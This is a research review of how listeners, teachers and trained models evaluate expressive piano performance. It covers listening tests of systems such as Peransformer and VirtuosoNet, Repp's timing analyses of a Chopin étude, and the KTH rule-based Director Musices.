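A single overall score can't show which aspect of a performance listeners disliked. In the 2025 test of *Peransformer*, sixty people heard the first minute of five pieces in several versions and rated each version separately for expressiveness in timing, in loudness and overall, on a seven-point scale. The researchers used the same sampled piano sound throughout and removed the pedalling.

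Listeners rated Peransformer and the graph-based version of VirtuosoNet close to the human performances for loudness, but no better than the plain score for timing, where the human performances were clearly ahead. The human performances also had the highest overall ratings.

The researchers' error measurements suggest why this matters for training. They compared each version with recorded performances, using 13 pieces from their test collection.

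| Version | Squared error, time between notes | Squared error, velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Another human performance | 0.007 | 169 |
| VirtuosoNet, graph-based version | 0.010 | 137 |
| Peransformer | 0.021 | 234 |
| Plain score | 0.020 | 799 |

The graph-based VirtuosoNet had about half the timing error of the plain score, but listeners did not find its timing noticeably more expressive than the score's. Its velocities were closer to the recordings than another pianist's, which fits the earlier finding that a model near the average of many pianists can have a smaller error than a real pianist.

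The researchers also trained the model without its discriminator. This version had lower errors for velocity and duration, but when they inspected its output, they found it less expressive and closer to the plain score.

The listening test is flawed because the researchers discarded every response that rated the plain score above the human performance overall, treating it as a sign of carelessness. Some of those listeners may have been careless, but others may have preferred a steady performance, as many raters at RenCon seem to have preferred one to poorly varied performances. Discarding their responses necessarily widens the gap in ratings between the human performance and the plain score. The finding that the models' timing was no better than the score's is less affected, because the exclusion rule did not depend on how listeners rated the models.

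"Expressive" also does not quite mean "good". A pianist who exaggerates every phrase can be very expressive, but a teacher would want to correct the exaggeration.

### Trained and untrained ears

If pianists acquire evaluative judgment through training, trained pianists should be the most informative listeners. In *Expressive Robotic Pianist*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared three groups of listeners. Their robot is a mechanical hand that learned by trial and error in a simulation. It received rewards for hitting the right keys, moving its fingers like a human pianist and matching the velocities (and so the loudness) of a reference performance. A simpler version lacked the last two rewards.

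Participants ranked four sound recordings of an excerpt from Beethoven's *Für Elise*, two by humans and one by each version of the robot. On average, all three groups ranked the two human recordings highest, followed by the expressive robot's and then the simpler robot's. Which of these differences were statistically significant depended on the group.

| Listeners | Number | Humans against expressive robot | Expressive against simpler robot |
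|---|---|---|---|
| Formally trained pianists | 24 | humans significantly higher | expressive significantly higher |
| General piano education | 64 | no significant difference | no significant difference reported |
| No training | 37 | no significant difference | expressive significantly higher |

The trained pianists were the only group whose rankings clearly separated the humans from the better robot, even though they were the smallest group and a significant difference is harder to find in a smaller group. They either heard a larger difference than the other groups did or agreed more about it. Liang and colleagues conclude that non-professional audiences cannot distinguish the robot from a human, but this goes beyond the test, which asked people to rank the recordings, not to identify the players.

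The researchers also do not report a direct test of the difference between groups. Without one, a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not show that the groups differ. The results don't improve steadily with training either, since untrained listeners separated the two robots more clearly than the larger group with some piano education did.

The robot is a weak test of whether imitation teaches judgment, because it learned each piece separately and followed a human recording, so a person had already made the musical decisions. It fell short mainly in carrying them out. In the excerpt, only half of its notes were at the same broad loudness level as the reference. The study is more useful as evidence about listeners, since it suggests that a general audience can miss shortcomings that trained pianists hear.

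Non-musicians also did worse in the cello test. They were right about 171 of 306 clips, or 56 per cent, only slightly better than guessing, while the other participants were right about 78 per cent of the time. The Kuhlau test found no such effect of expertise, but its recordings all came from the same piano and had none of the scratchy or missing notes that can expose a robot. Training seems to help when the performances differ in something musicians have learned to hear and listeners are asked about that difference.

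### Why two recent tests disagree

*Pianist Transformer* reports that listeners ranked the model first about as often as they ranked a human pianist first, but at RenCon the human won easily. The two tests differed in almost every way.

| | Pianist Transformer's test | RenCon 2025 final |
|---|---|---|
| Best system | Pianist Transformer | VirtuosoNet |
| Music | openings of six existing pieces | one newly composed piece |
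| Length | about 15 seconds each | all 94 bars |
| Sound | sampled piano, heard online | Disklavier in a concert hall, except for Contin-U's audio |
| Listeners | 39, of whom 6 had over ten years' training | 48 conference attendees, of whom 21 were performers |

The simplest explanation is that the best systems in the two tests were different. Pianist Transformer did not enter RenCon, and in its own test it ranked significantly higher than both versions of VirtuosoNet. Those two versions and the plain score together received only 36.5 per cent of first places, not much more than the human alone. Both tests suggest that VirtuosoNet plays less well than a human, so they do not contradict each other, and a newer model may have closed much of the gap.

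However, the online test's 15-second clips also favoured a close result, because they were too short to show how a player shapes a longer passage. Research described in the 2018 review found that listeners make up their minds about a performance quickly, but that their final judgments differ significantly from their initial ones, so the test recorded only initial judgments.

Familiar repertoire also helps a model, especially one whose training data may have included other recordings of the test pieces. At RenCon, no model could have trained on recordings of the test piece, because it was new.

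The sound and the audience probably mattered too. In the online test, the human performances averaged only 3.29 out of 5 for human-likeness, while Cho's performance received 4.40 for overall quality. Listeners were asked different questions, so the two ratings are not directly comparable. Still, the low rating suggests that much of what makes a pianist impressive was lost in short clips of a sampled piano. A model can match a human performance more easily when listeners barely notice the human's strengths.

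RenCon's audience had more musical experience, but about 70 per cent of the raters were researchers, many of whom presumably knew how computer-generated performances tend to go wrong. They may have identified the human performer partly by recognising these faults in the systems' performances. An audience of piano teachers might have ranked the systems differently.

RenCon bears more directly on judgment because experienced listeners rated the quality of a complete performance, and no system could have copied a recording of the piece. A model matching Cho there would have been much stronger evidence of judgment than the near-tie in the online test. But Cho's win is weaker evidence that the models lack judgment, because they could also have lost through poor pedalling or badly matched loudness. The result also applies only to the systems that entered, the best of which dates from 2019.

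The obvious next step is to put Pianist Transformer through a test like RenCon's. This could happen fairly soon, since the contest plans to return every two to three years (RenCon, 2025). The next new piece could include passages where the usual habits go wrong. Bang's variations imitate four familiar composers, so a model could do well on each by applying the habits that suit that composer, as long as it detected the changes in style.

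A listening test could also ask listeners to mark the places where a performance goes wrong as they hear them. RenCon collected one score per performance, along with optional comments. A rating of 3.62 for 94 bars may mean that VirtuosoNet's performance was slightly dull throughout, or that it was very good except for the ending.

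## How much of a judge's verdict the measured quantities explain

Performance models learn from timing, loudness, articulation and sometimes pedalling. If expert judges respond mainly to something else, a model could learn these quantities perfectly and still miss what the judges care about. Bruno Repp, whose averaged performances listeners rated highly, tested this in the late 1990s. He measured many performances of the opening of Chopin's Étude in E major, asked judges to rate them, and checked how well the measurements predicted the ratings.

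### Five bars, 115 recordings

In *A microcosm of musical expression*, Repp (1998) timed the opening five bars in the 115 recordings by 108 pianists mentioned earlier. He displayed each sound wave on a computer and marked, by eye and by ear, where every note or chord began. The passage suits this method because it is slow and, after the upbeat, a note or chord begins on every sixteenth note. The score therefore gives 36 equal intervals, and almost all the variation in their lengths comes from the pianist.

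The pianists' median tempos ranged from about 22 to 47 beats a minute, all slower than the 50 printed in most editions. Repp used principal components analysis to compare the shapes of their timing. This method finds a few basic patterns that can be mixed to approximate each pianist's timing. Four patterns accounted for 76 per cent of the variation. In the table, a gesture is a short group of melody notes that ends on a long note while the accompaniment continues.

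| Timing strategy | Share of the variation | A pianist who shows it clearly |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down at the end of each gesture | 31% | Dezső Ránki |
| Linger at the start of a gesture, then speed up with no slowing at the end | 17% | Robert Lortat |
| Hold the first downbeat very long and vary little after that | 17% | Dinorah Varsi |
| Slow down in the accompaniment before a gesture, and a little at the gesture's end | 11% | Samson François |

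Repp found that the pianists' mixtures of these strategies were spread fairly evenly over the range of possibilities and did not form distinct groups. This suggests to him that the pianists agreed about the structure of the passage but shaped it differently. Some also changed their approach between recordings. György Cziffra's two recordings, made many years apart, had a correlation of only 0.41, no higher than one would expect from two different pianists.

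The strategy of lingering and then speeding up differs most from the average of all the performances. It also goes against what listeners expect, since people with and without musical training expected timing close to the average pattern in Repp's experiments with the same passage. In another article from that year, Repp (1998) mentions related patterns when people try to play like a metronome or tap along with one. Yet Alfred Cortot and several other celebrated pianists used the unusual strategy, and Repp thought it could work very well. A model that treats distance from the average as a fault would give them lower scores.

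### Four judges and sixteen variables

In the last part of the project, Repp had four judges repeatedly rate the overall aesthetic quality of more than 100 of these performances on a 10-point scale. He then tried to predict the ratings from 16 variables that summarised each performance's timing and loudness. The variables explained only 9 to 18 per cent of the variance in the ratings, depending on the judge.

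Explaining 18 per cent of the variance improves predictions only slightly. If a judge's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, someone who guessed the judge's average for every recording would typically be wrong by about 1.5 points. Explaining that much of the variance reduces the typical error to 1.36 points.

Repp also synthesised performances that copied the pianists' timing and were otherwise identical. For these, timing variables explained 53 per cent of the variance in one judge's ratings. The judge did not necessarily care more about timing in this test. When nothing else varies, timing accounts for a larger share of a smaller total, as these invented variances show:

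| Source of variation in the ratings | Synthesised versions | Real recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Everything else about the playing and the sound | 0 | 5.0 |
| The judge's own inconsistency | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Share explained by timing | 53% | 14% |

Timing has exactly the same effect on the judge in both columns. The percentage is small for real recordings because they also differ in many other ways, not because judges ignore timing.

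Repp concluded that the judges' impressions of the real recordings rested mainly on things he had not measured, such as texture, tone, or subtler features of timing and loudness. He also concluded that very different patterns of timing and loudness are acceptable in the same music, as long as more important aspects of the performance are right.

The percentages for the real recordings may even be too high, because a regression with many variables fits some of the noise in its data. With 115 performances, 16 columns of random numbers would explain about 16/114, or 14 per cent, of the variance on average. Repp's variables therefore explain a little of the variance in the ratings if his figures are corrected for this, and perhaps almost none if they are not.

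However, everyone in the sample was good enough to make a commercial recording. Nobody's timing was hopeless, so timing had less chance to affect the ratings than it would in a mixed group of beginners and professionals. A study by Johnson that Gabrielsson reviews compared four recordings of a Mozart horn concerto, two that experts considered exceptional and two they considered inferior. The exceptional players varied their timing much more. Five professional musicians also rated the musicianship of each note, and their ratings tended to rise with the amount of variation. Four recordings are very few, but they suggest that timing can distinguish good playing from mediocre, even if it does little to distinguish one famous pianist from another.

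### What a sound recording hides

Repp's measurements were accurate. He unknowingly measured two of the performances twice, one of them because a CD under another pianist's name contained the same recording, and in both cases the two sets of timings correlated at 0.998. The bigger problem is that he had no way to measure many aspects of a pianist's playing from sound alone.

| Feature | Repp's measurements | Computer-controlled piano |
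|---|---|---|
| Timing from one note or chord to the next | yes | yes |
| Loudness from one note or chord to the next | yes | as velocity |
| Timing of the notes within a chord | no | yes |
| Balance of loudness within a chord | no | as velocity |
| Articulation | no | yes |
| Pedalling | no | yes |
| Sound of the instrument, the room and the recording | no | no |

Experts differ from students in some of the missing features. According to Gabrielsson, Palmer found that pianists tend to play the melody note of a chord 20 to 50 milliseconds before the others, and that experts do this more than students. Researchers disagree about how much of this lead is a timing decision and how much is a side effect of striking the melody note harder, since a faster hammer reaches its string sooner. Either way, the lead helps the melody stand out, and Repp's variables did not include it.

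Gabrielsson suggests in his summary of the project that "touch", which pianists often talk about but find hard to define, may matter more than timing and loudness. But if touch means how a player balances chords, overlaps notes and times the pedal, a computer-controlled piano already records most of it.

Repp's result is therefore weaker evidence against performance models than it seems. It shows that a summary of timing and loudness misses most of what judges respond to, but models trained on key presses are given much more information than that summary contains. Dhiman's audio networks predicted ratings fairly well from sound synthesised from key presses, so key presses can contain much of what raters hear.

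Some of what the judges heard was outside the pianist's control. The oldest recordings, from the 1920s, have more noise and a narrower range of frequencies. Timmers notes that it is unclear whether listeners can ignore differences in recording quality or an unfamiliar style of playing. If Repp's judges marked down a 1927 recording because it was scratchy, measurements of the playing would not have predicted the lower rating, and a model of performance would not need to learn it.

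The instrument's sound is harder to dismiss, because good pianists adjust to it. In a study of how musicians evaluate performances, Thompson, Williamon and Valentine recorded two pianists on a Disklavier and played the files back on it. Low-velocity notes sounded unevenly or not at all, so the researchers had to edit the trills in a Bach prelude. When a pianist hears a note fail and plays the next one harder, the key data record the harder stroke but not the sound that prompted it.

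### Effects that do not add up

Another possible reason for the low percentages is the method. Like the weighted sums described earlier, an ordinary linear regression misses cases where one choice is good only in combination with another. Suppose that judges like a phrase ending that gets slower and softer, and also one that presses on and gets louder, but dislike the other two combinations:

| | Softer | Louder |
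|---|---|---|
| Slower | 8 | 4 |
| Faster | 4 | 8 |

Slower, faster, softer and louder endings all have an average rating of 6. If pianists play all four combinations equally often, a regression on tempo and loudness explains none of the variance, although the two together completely determine the rating. Similarly, if judges dislike both stiff and exaggerated timing, a straight line through their ratings may be nearly flat even though timing affects them.

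Real ratings are unlikely to be this extreme, but listeners probably do respond to combinations. Langner and Goebl (2003) point out that researchers usually analyse one parameter at a time, whereas we never hear one in isolation, and the impression a performance makes normally comes from all of them together. Repp found that timing and loudness were largely independent in the étude, but *Expressive coupling and textural dissociation in classical piano performance*, a study of the ASAP recordings, finds that across a wider repertoire, performances with more flexible timing also tend to have a wider range of loudness. Repp's five bars may be too short to show the connection. At RenCon, too, tempo and loudness changed together smoothly in the two best-rated performances.

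A detail's effect on the verdict can also depend on where in the piece it occurs. Waddell (2018), in *Time to Decide*, inserted errors into recordings and had 42 musicians rate the performances continuously. An error at the start of a piece lowered the final rating. The same error at the return of the opening material caused a temporary drop but had no significant effect on the final rating. A variable that counted errors would have the same value for both performances.

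A neural network can represent combinations and positions like these, so Repp's percentages are closer to a minimum than a maximum for what timing and loudness can explain. But learning such effects takes many more rated performances than fitting a regression with 16 variables.

### How far judges agree

If a judge gives the same recording 7 on Monday and 5 on Thursday, a model can't predict the difference from the recording, which hasn't changed. This inconsistency limits how well any model can do. If the judge's ratings on the two days have a correlation of r across many recordings, even a perfect model of the judge's stable opinion explains only a share r of the variance in one day's ratings.

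Repp reports that his judges' ratings had "reasonable reliability and modest intercorrelations", meaning they agreed fairly well with themselves and less well with one another. Inconsistency can't explain most of his result. If a judge's repeated ratings had a correlation of 0.6, variables could explain at most 60 per cent of the variance in those ratings, and variables that explained 18 per cent would still leave more than two thirds of the judge's stable opinion unexplained. For inconsistency to account for the whole gap, the correlation would have to be about 0.18, which is too low to count as reasonable reliability.

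Disagreement between judges sets a stricter limit. Suppose two judges' ratings each have a correlation of 0.7 with the same judge's earlier ratings and 0.4 with the other judge's. A model that learned the first judge's stable opinion perfectly would explain 70 per cent of the variance in that judge's ratings, but only 0.4²/0.7, or about 23 per cent, of the variance in the second judge's. Averaging many judges' ratings gives a more stable target but hides the differences between judges, much as averaging performances hides the differences between pianists.

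Some of those differences are matters of taste. In *The adjudication of six performances of a Chopin Etude*, five experienced adjudicators each named the qualities they listened for, then rated the recordings on them. This makes it possible to tell whether two judges disagree about a performance or are listening for different things. *A Critical Ear* (2016) examined 100 reviews of Beethoven sonata recordings, published in the magazine *Gramophone* between 1934 and 2010, to find the critics' criteria. The critics praised or faulted the intensity, coherence and complexity of the playing, and the pianist's sureness, comprehension and endeavour. No single expressive parameter corresponds to comprehension. A critic infers it from the way many details fit together, and two critics who understand a sonata differently may judge the pianist's comprehension differently.

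*Analytic Context and Aesthetic Properties* goes further, arguing that the aesthetic properties of a performance arise from both its changes of tempo and loudness and the context in which a listener places them. If so, a model would have to represent something about the listener as well as the playing, and two judges could disagree without either being mistaken.

Other influences, such as the sight of the performer, have less to do with taste. *Eye of the Beholder* (Waddell and Williamon, 2017) reviews research that casts doubt on how reliable and consistent expert judges are. It cites a meta-analysis in which seeing the performer changed ratings by about half a standard deviation on average. In an experiment by Chia-Jung Tsay, people tried to pick the winners of piano competitions from six-second clips of the three finalists. People who watched silent video did better than chance, but those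 who heard the music did not, with or without video and regardless of musical training. The finalists were presumably close in quality, and six seconds is very little music, but the result suggests that what the juries saw had some influence on their decisions.

In their own experiment, Waddell and Williamon showed each of 105 people one of five versions of a filmed Chopin étude. A serious error midway lowered the final rating only when the pianist also looked frustrated. The error alone briefly lowered the musicians' ratings, and the frustrated look alone had no effect. These findings apply to competition results, which researchers sometimes use as verdicts on the playing, but not to Repp's judges, who heard only sound.

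Ratings also depend on how much music the judges hear. Thompson and colleagues asked 33 musicians to rate performances of two preludes continuously. The musicians typically gave a first rating after 15 to 20 seconds, made their largest revisions within the first minute, and tended to raise their ratings as they listened. The bars Repp measured last about 20 seconds at a typical tempo, so judges who heard little more than that were giving something close to a first impression. Gabrielsson also thought the conditions for the ratings were not ideal.

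Asking judges for more detail doesn't always help. Thompson and colleagues describe a persistent finding that evaluators fail to distinguish between aspects such as technique and musicality, although experienced listeners are sure that they can. Judges may be unable to separate the two, or performances that are strong in one may usually be strong in the other. If a judge's marks for both mostly reflect one overall impression, collecting them separately gives a model little more to learn from.

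### Imitating expression that makes no sense

Pianists learn partly by imitating other players, so how they imitate is relevant to what a model might learn by imitation. Clarke (1993), in *Imitating and Evaluating Real and Transformed Musical Performances*, had pianists listen to a melody and try to reproduce the performance. Some performances were real recordings of another pianist, and others were altered in one of three ways that disturbed the relationship between the expression and the structure of the music. Two alterations shifted the pattern of lengthening and shortening onto the wrong notes of the melody, and the third inverted the pattern, so that lengthened notes were shortened and shortened notes were lengthened.

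The more an alteration disturbed the relationship, the less accurate the imitations were and the less consistent across attempts. If the pianists had just memorized a list of note lengths, a shifted list should have been as easy to reproduce as the original. Clarke takes the result as support for a generative model of expression, in which players work out the structure of the music and produce the expression from it. A pianist imitating a performance then only has to remember how the other player treated the structure, and can regenerate the details.

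The pianists could still imitate the altered versions to some extent, so Clarke accepts that the generative model is incomplete. They had three attempts at each version, and clearly improved only on the longer melodies with shifted patterns. One tentative explanation is that a pianist can remember a melody of 10 or 15 notes as a kind of snapshot and copy it directly, but a melody of more than 30 notes is too long for that, so the pianist has to find some structure in it. The upside-down version may have been too strange for the pianists to find any structure.

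In a second experiment, listeners rated how much they liked the same performances. The less accurately pianists had imitated a version, the less listeners tended to like it. People therefore seem to use the same understanding of the music to imitate a performance and to evaluate it. This doesn't show that imitation produces the understanding, because the pianists had it before the experiment began.

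Familiarity could explain part of the result. The altered versions were unfamiliar as well as senseless, and people find unfamiliar things harder to copy and often like them less. Repp later asked pianists to imitate less typical versions of the Chopin étude, and Gabrielsson reports that the pianists' idea of the typical version influenced their attempts. They may have been falling back on habit rather than rejecting bad playing.

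A similar experiment on a performance model would train one copy on real performances and another on altered ones, then compare how well each learned. For the linear basis-function models, the result for upside-down expression can be worked out mathematically. Turning the expression upside down reverses the sign of every recorded tempo value on the models' logarithmic scale. The best weights then reverse their signs too, and the squared error stays exactly the same. A linear model can therefore learn to rush every phrase ending where Magaloff slowed down as easily as it learned the original, without the difficulty the pianists had.

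A recurrent network trained from scratch would probably behave much the same way. A slowdown one beat after every phrase ending is as regular as a slowdown at the ending, and the network can predict its position from the earlier notes.

A model already trained on a large collection of good playing is a more interesting case, because what it has learned could interfere with its imitation. VirtuosoNet can be compared directly with Clarke's pianists because its encoder lets it attempt to reproduce a given performance. A researcher could give it real and altered performances of the same piece and measure how accurately it reproduced each. It would probably reproduce the altered ones less accurately, but this alone would not show judgment, because a model that had learned only what is typical would do the same.

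Repp's recordings could be used to separate the two explanations. Cortot's timing in the étude is unusual but effective. A researcher could construct altered versions whose timing is as far from the average as Cortot's, ask experts to confirm that they sound wrong, and compare how accurately a model reproduces those versions and Cortot's. A model that had learned only what is typical should reproduce both with similar accuracy. If a model reproduced Cortot's timing more accurately, and did the same with other pianists' unusual but successful choices, it would be responding to something that the experts also hear.

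## Learning from an expert's verdicts

The KTH model, whose makers refined its rules by asking an expert musician what sounded wrong, is the best-known alternative to learning from demonstrations.

The project began in 1977, when researchers at the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm connected a singing machine to a small computer. The machine produced excellent vowels, but its melodies sounded musically empty. A year later Johan Sundberg started working on the problem with Lars Frydén, a musician and teacher. Anders Friberg joined in 1984 and wrote Director Musices, the program that contains the rules. Roberto Bresin later combined the rules with neural networks that learned from performances.

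### Propose, listen, revise

Friberg (1995), in *A Quantitative Rule System for Musical Performance*, describes the group's method, which they borrowed from research on artificial speech:

1. Frydén or a colleague suggests a principle, for instance that players make short notes even shorter.
2. A researcher writes it as a rule with exact amounts.
3. The program applies the rule to a piece of music.
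4. Frydén listens and says what is wrong, and the researcher revises the rule.

They repeated this until the result satisfied them, then tried the rule on other pieces. The exact amounts were crucial. To work out how an effect should depend on note length, they found the best amount for each of two extreme lengths and drew a straight line between them. If the notes in between sounded wrong, they tried a curve.

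Friberg chose not to simply measure recordings, since one deviation can have several causes. A pianist may play a note late because a phrase is ending, because the melody is about to leap, or both, and the recording shows only the total delay. In a synthesised performance, a researcher can change one factor and keep the rest fixed, so the expert's verdict applies to that factor.

Besides giving verdicts, Frydén formed the hypotheses and broke the task into parts, according to Friberg, so much of what he knew reached the program as explicit principles. He used his tacit judgment when he listened. The finished program, Director Musices, contains the rules he approved but not the judgment he used to approve them, so it can't detect when its own performance has gone wrong, let alone rank two pianists.

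The method relies on the judgment of very few listeners. Friberg lists this as a weakness, along with the somewhat arbitrary choice of some parameters, and says these weaknesses are why the group also measured real performances.

### Two rules and a calculation

Most of the rules change a note's loudness or length, and the program adds up their effects:

change = k₁ × (effect of rule 1) + k₂ × (effect of rule 2) + …

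Each k is a weight that the user can adjust. The normal value is 1, zero switches the rule off, and a negative value reverses it. Friberg (1991), in *Generative Rules for Music Performance*, gives the formulas. One of the simplest rules, High Loud, makes higher notes louder:

change in loudness = k × (N − 60) / 4 decibels

N is the number of the key in semitones, with middle C at 60, so a note an octave higher is 3 decibels louder.

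Phrase Arch speeds the music up at the start of a phrase and slows it down towards the end, with loudness rising and falling along with the tempo. Friberg's tempo curves are quadratic. A simplified formula for the slowing half is

extra length = k × a × ((x − p) / (1 − p))²

where x is the position in the phrase, from 0 to 1, p is the point where the music is fastest, and a is the extra length of the last note. The curve is flat at p, so the slowing begins gently. The full rule has more settings, including which level of phrase to shape.

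The descending phrase from the earlier weighted-sum example (C, A, G and E, with beats of 0.60 seconds) shows how the rules combine. Suppose that the music is fastest at the C, that a is 18 per cent, and that every k is 1. The A is a third of the way from the fastest point to the end, so Phrase Arch lengthens it by 18 × (1/3)², or 2 per cent.

A third rule, Melodic Charge, emphasises notes that stand out against the current chord. Over a C major chord, C has a charge of 0, G 1, A 3 and E 4. Each unit of charge makes the note 0.2 decibels louder and about 0.67 per cent longer.

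| Note | High Loud | Melodic Charge, loudness | Total loudness | Phrase Arch | Melodic Charge, length | Beat length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 3.00 dB | 0 | 3.00 dB | 0 | 0 | 0.600 s |
| A | 2.25 dB | 0.60 dB | 2.85 dB | 2% | 2.0% | 0.624 s |
| G | 1.75 dB | 0.20 dB | 1.95 dB | 8% | 0.7% | 0.652 s |
| E | 1.00 dB | 0.80 dB | 1.80 dB | 18% | 2.7% | 0.724 s |

The phrase gets softer and slower, as it did in the earlier example. (The table leaves out Phrase Arch's effect on loudness, which would soften the ending further.) The arithmetic is much the same as in a linear basis-function model, but the numbers here came from Frydén's judgments by ear, while the trained model's come from a least-squares fit. The 1991 rules also relied on a person to enter the chords and mark the phrases.

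Adding effects together is simple, but no rule adjusts for the effects of the others, and Friberg reports that this occasionally produces unwanted results. Some rules also conflict. Harmonic Charge, which builds towards unusual chords, partly contradicts Phrase Arch, so the user has to choose between them.

### Do other musicians agree with Frydén?

The Stockholm group tested this by letting skilled musicians set the weights of six rules. The musicians set the weight of Duration Contrast, which shortens and softens short notes, to zero. They set the other five to amounts close to the smallest they could hear. These results showed that one expert's approval was not enough to establish a rule.

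A rule for swing did better, because the setting listeners preferred nearly matched a measured performance. In jazz, players lengthen the first of each pair of eighth notes and shorten the second. At a weight of 1, the rule changes each note's length by 22 per cent. At the tempo of one jazz piece, listeners preferred a weight of 1.8, which makes the first note about 2.33 times as long as the second. A separate measurement of a jazz performance had found an average ratio of 2.38.

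### Fitting the rules to real pianists

If the rules describe good playing, some setting of the weights should reproduce what a good pianist does. Several researchers have looked for one.

Friberg fitted the Phrase Arch rule alone to Repp's measurements of 28 performances of the first nine bars of Schumann's *Träumerei*. He found settings that matched the timing reasonably well, but even this one rule needed 18 parameters, and he did not test the settings on other music.

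Sundberg and colleagues adjusted the weights by hand to match one pianist's timing in the first 20 bars of a slow movement by Mozart. No single weight for Phrase Arch worked throughout, so they fitted each phrase separately. Phrase Arch usually matched best. Duration Contrast sometimes helped, but with a negative weight, meaning that the pianist lengthened short notes that the rule would shorten.

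The largest attempt was also the least successful. Kroiss tried to find one set of weights for complete Mozart sonatas played by a Viennese pianist, using a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly mixes and alters its best candidates. He found none that fitted better than his baseline.

Zanon and De Poli then let the weights change every bar or two. Their results were hard to interpret except in the Mozart movement, where the weights differed considerably from those Sundberg's group had found for the same performance. The two studies divided the music differently, which may explain some of the difference in weights. But the difference also suggests that quite different combinations of rules can describe the same playing. If so, nobody can infer the pianist's reasons from the weights.

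A poor fit doesn't mean the rules are bad. Peter and colleagues showed that distance from a particular recording is an unreliable measure of quality, and a performance built from the rules could be good without resembling this pianist's. The failures do show that a pianist's playing is not a fixed mixture of these rules, since the pianist shapes one phrase strongly and the next hardly at all. In Director Musices, the user decides how strongly to shape each phrase, so Friberg calls the user a kind of "meta-performer". He adds that the right amount of Phrase Arch depends on style and personal taste, with Romantic music taking much more than Baroque. Much of the evaluative judgment therefore still comes from the user rather than the program.

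### What won in 2025

Director Musices won the online round of RenCon 2025. The Phrase Arch rule shaped its timing, according to *RenCon 2025*, but a trained model set its loudness, so the win doesn't clearly show that learning from verdicts works better than learning from demonstrations.

Jones and Friberg (2023), in *Probing the underlying principles of dynamics in piano performances*, describe the loudness model. They removed all expressive markings from 30 single-line melodies in three historical styles and had 20 pianists play them on a Disklavier. From 48 features of the score, the model predicted the pianists' average loudness with an R² of 0.66. Models of individual pianists had been much less accurate, partly because individual pianists differ in ways that averaging 20 players mostly removes.

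The most useful single predictor was the old High Loud principle, which many of the pianists also mentioned in their written comments. As with Widmer's rules about leaps, demonstrations would have been enough to find a principle that the Stockholm group had checked by ear.

Friberg says that even the timing rule, Phrase Arch, came from measurements of performances, and that the group then developed it in their usual way. The contest entry therefore combined a rule suggested by recordings with a model trained on them. A fairer comparison would enter the purely rule-based version and the trained version separately, playing the same piece on the same piano.

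### Teaching a program to rate

In the KTH method, a person judges a program's playing. Other researchers have trained programs to do the judging, using people's ratings of performances as training data. Such a program receives a performance and predicts its ratings.

PercePiano, one of the larger collections for this purpose, has 1,202 eight-bar segments of classical piano performances, each lasting roughly 10 to 30 seconds. People rated the segments on 19 scales, including timing, touch, pedal clarity, balance, drama and sophistication. A statistical method combined each segment's ratings into scores between 0 and 1. Dhiman describes the raters as crowdworkers, so it is safer to treat the scores as listeners' opinions than as expert verdicts.

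In the January 2026 study described earlier, Dhiman used pretrained audio networks to predict these scores. For the best of them, MuQ, Dhiman kept the network fixed and trained a small additional network to predict the 19 scores from its output, averaged over the segment. On pieces left out of training, the best version reached an R² of 0.537, compared with 0.347 for the model that received only the key presses, although that model's makers had reported 0.397. The audio version was better on every scale, with some of the largest gains in timing and brightness of tone.

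These figures are much higher than those Repp got from his 16 variables, but they don't yet show that the model can distinguish a better pianist from a worse one. When Dhiman applied it to 631 recordings of 206 pieces, the scores of different pianists playing the same piece had a standard deviation of only 0.020 on the scale from 0 to 1. On synthesised versions of 508 pieces, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.62 with expert judgments of the pieces' difficulty. Dhiman treats this as evidence that the model has learned something musically meaningful, but acknowledges that it captures the piece more than the performer.

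A model can have a high R² without learning to judge the playing. Suppose 60 per cent of the variation in a set of ratings comes from differences between pieces, because some are naturally more dramatic or energetic, and 40 per cent comes from the playing. A model that predicts a piece's average rating for every performance of it has an R² of 0.60, but it can't rank two performances of the same piece. Testing on new pieces doesn't rule this out, since a model can recognise a dramatic piece that wasn't in its training data.

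The small spread could have less damaging explanations. The recordings came from accomplished players, who may have deserved similar scores. Dhiman also trained the model on squared error, which pulls uncertain predictions towards the average. Reporting how well the model predicts differences between performances of the same piece would test these explanations.

### Teachers' ratings

The NeuroPiano collection, described in *How Does the Teacher Rate?* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), holds the piece nearly constant. It contains 104 recordings of 39 advanced students playing six standard exercises, such as scales, arpeggios and octaves. Forty-five professional pianists answered 12 questions about the playing, giving a written comment and a rating on a six-point scale.

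The teachers often disagreed. For most questions, their ratings fell within two points of each other in about 65 per cent of cases, but for dynamics and legato (smoothly connected playing) this happened only about half the time. Two points is a generous margin on a six-point scale. Two people who chose their ratings by rolling dice would be that close two thirds of the time, and three people 39 per cent of the time, which comes to about 55 per cent for this collection's mixture of pairs and threes. The real ratings clustered around 2 and 5, which would make accidental agreement rarer, so the teachers agreed more often than they would have by chance, though not by much.

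The researchers dropped the cases with the strongest disagreement, averaged the remaining ratings and trained several kinds of model to predict the averages. The table compares the best model that used features of the notes with guessing the average rating every time.

| Question | Average error, model | Average error, guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Are the note values uniform? | 1.13 | 1.31 |
| How clean is the attack? | 1.06 | 1.21 |
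| Is the rhythm correct? | 1.16 | 1.27 |
| Is the tempo constant? | 1.23 | 1.31 |
| Is the change in dynamics natural? | 1.27 | 1.28 |
| Is the legato even? | 1.19 | 1.19 |

The gains are modest, even though these are the best of many attempts. They are close to zero on the two questions the teachers disagreed on most. A model can't learn a shared standard if the teachers don't have one, although it might still learn each teacher's preferences with enough of that teacher's ratings.

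Features of the notes generally did at least as well as features of the sound, the opposite of Dhiman's result. But the audio features here were simple measurements, not the output of a network pretrained on recorded music. The exercises also test control more than interpretation. Whether a scale is even is among the most objective judgments in music, and the models struggled with that too.

### Can a model that plays also judge?

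A network trained to play must represent a lot about how pianists perform. Some of this could be useful for judging performances, even if nobody gave the network a verdict.

Evidence from human pianists suggests that playing well and judging well can develop separately. Jiang (2023), in *Expert and Novice Evaluations of Piano Performances*, recorded 21 mostly amateur pianists playing beginners' pieces. Four piano instructors rated all 83 recordings, and 17 of the players rated a selection. Jiang compared how well these 17 played with how closely their ratings matched the instructors' average. The correlation was 0.15, which is indistinguishable from zero, but with only 17 people the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.35 to 0.6.

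The amateurs were still decent judges. If we ignore ties, a typical player put two recordings in the same order as the instructors' average about 77 per cent of the time. They could recognise good playing well before they could produce it. A performance model might instead produce good playing without being able to recognise it.

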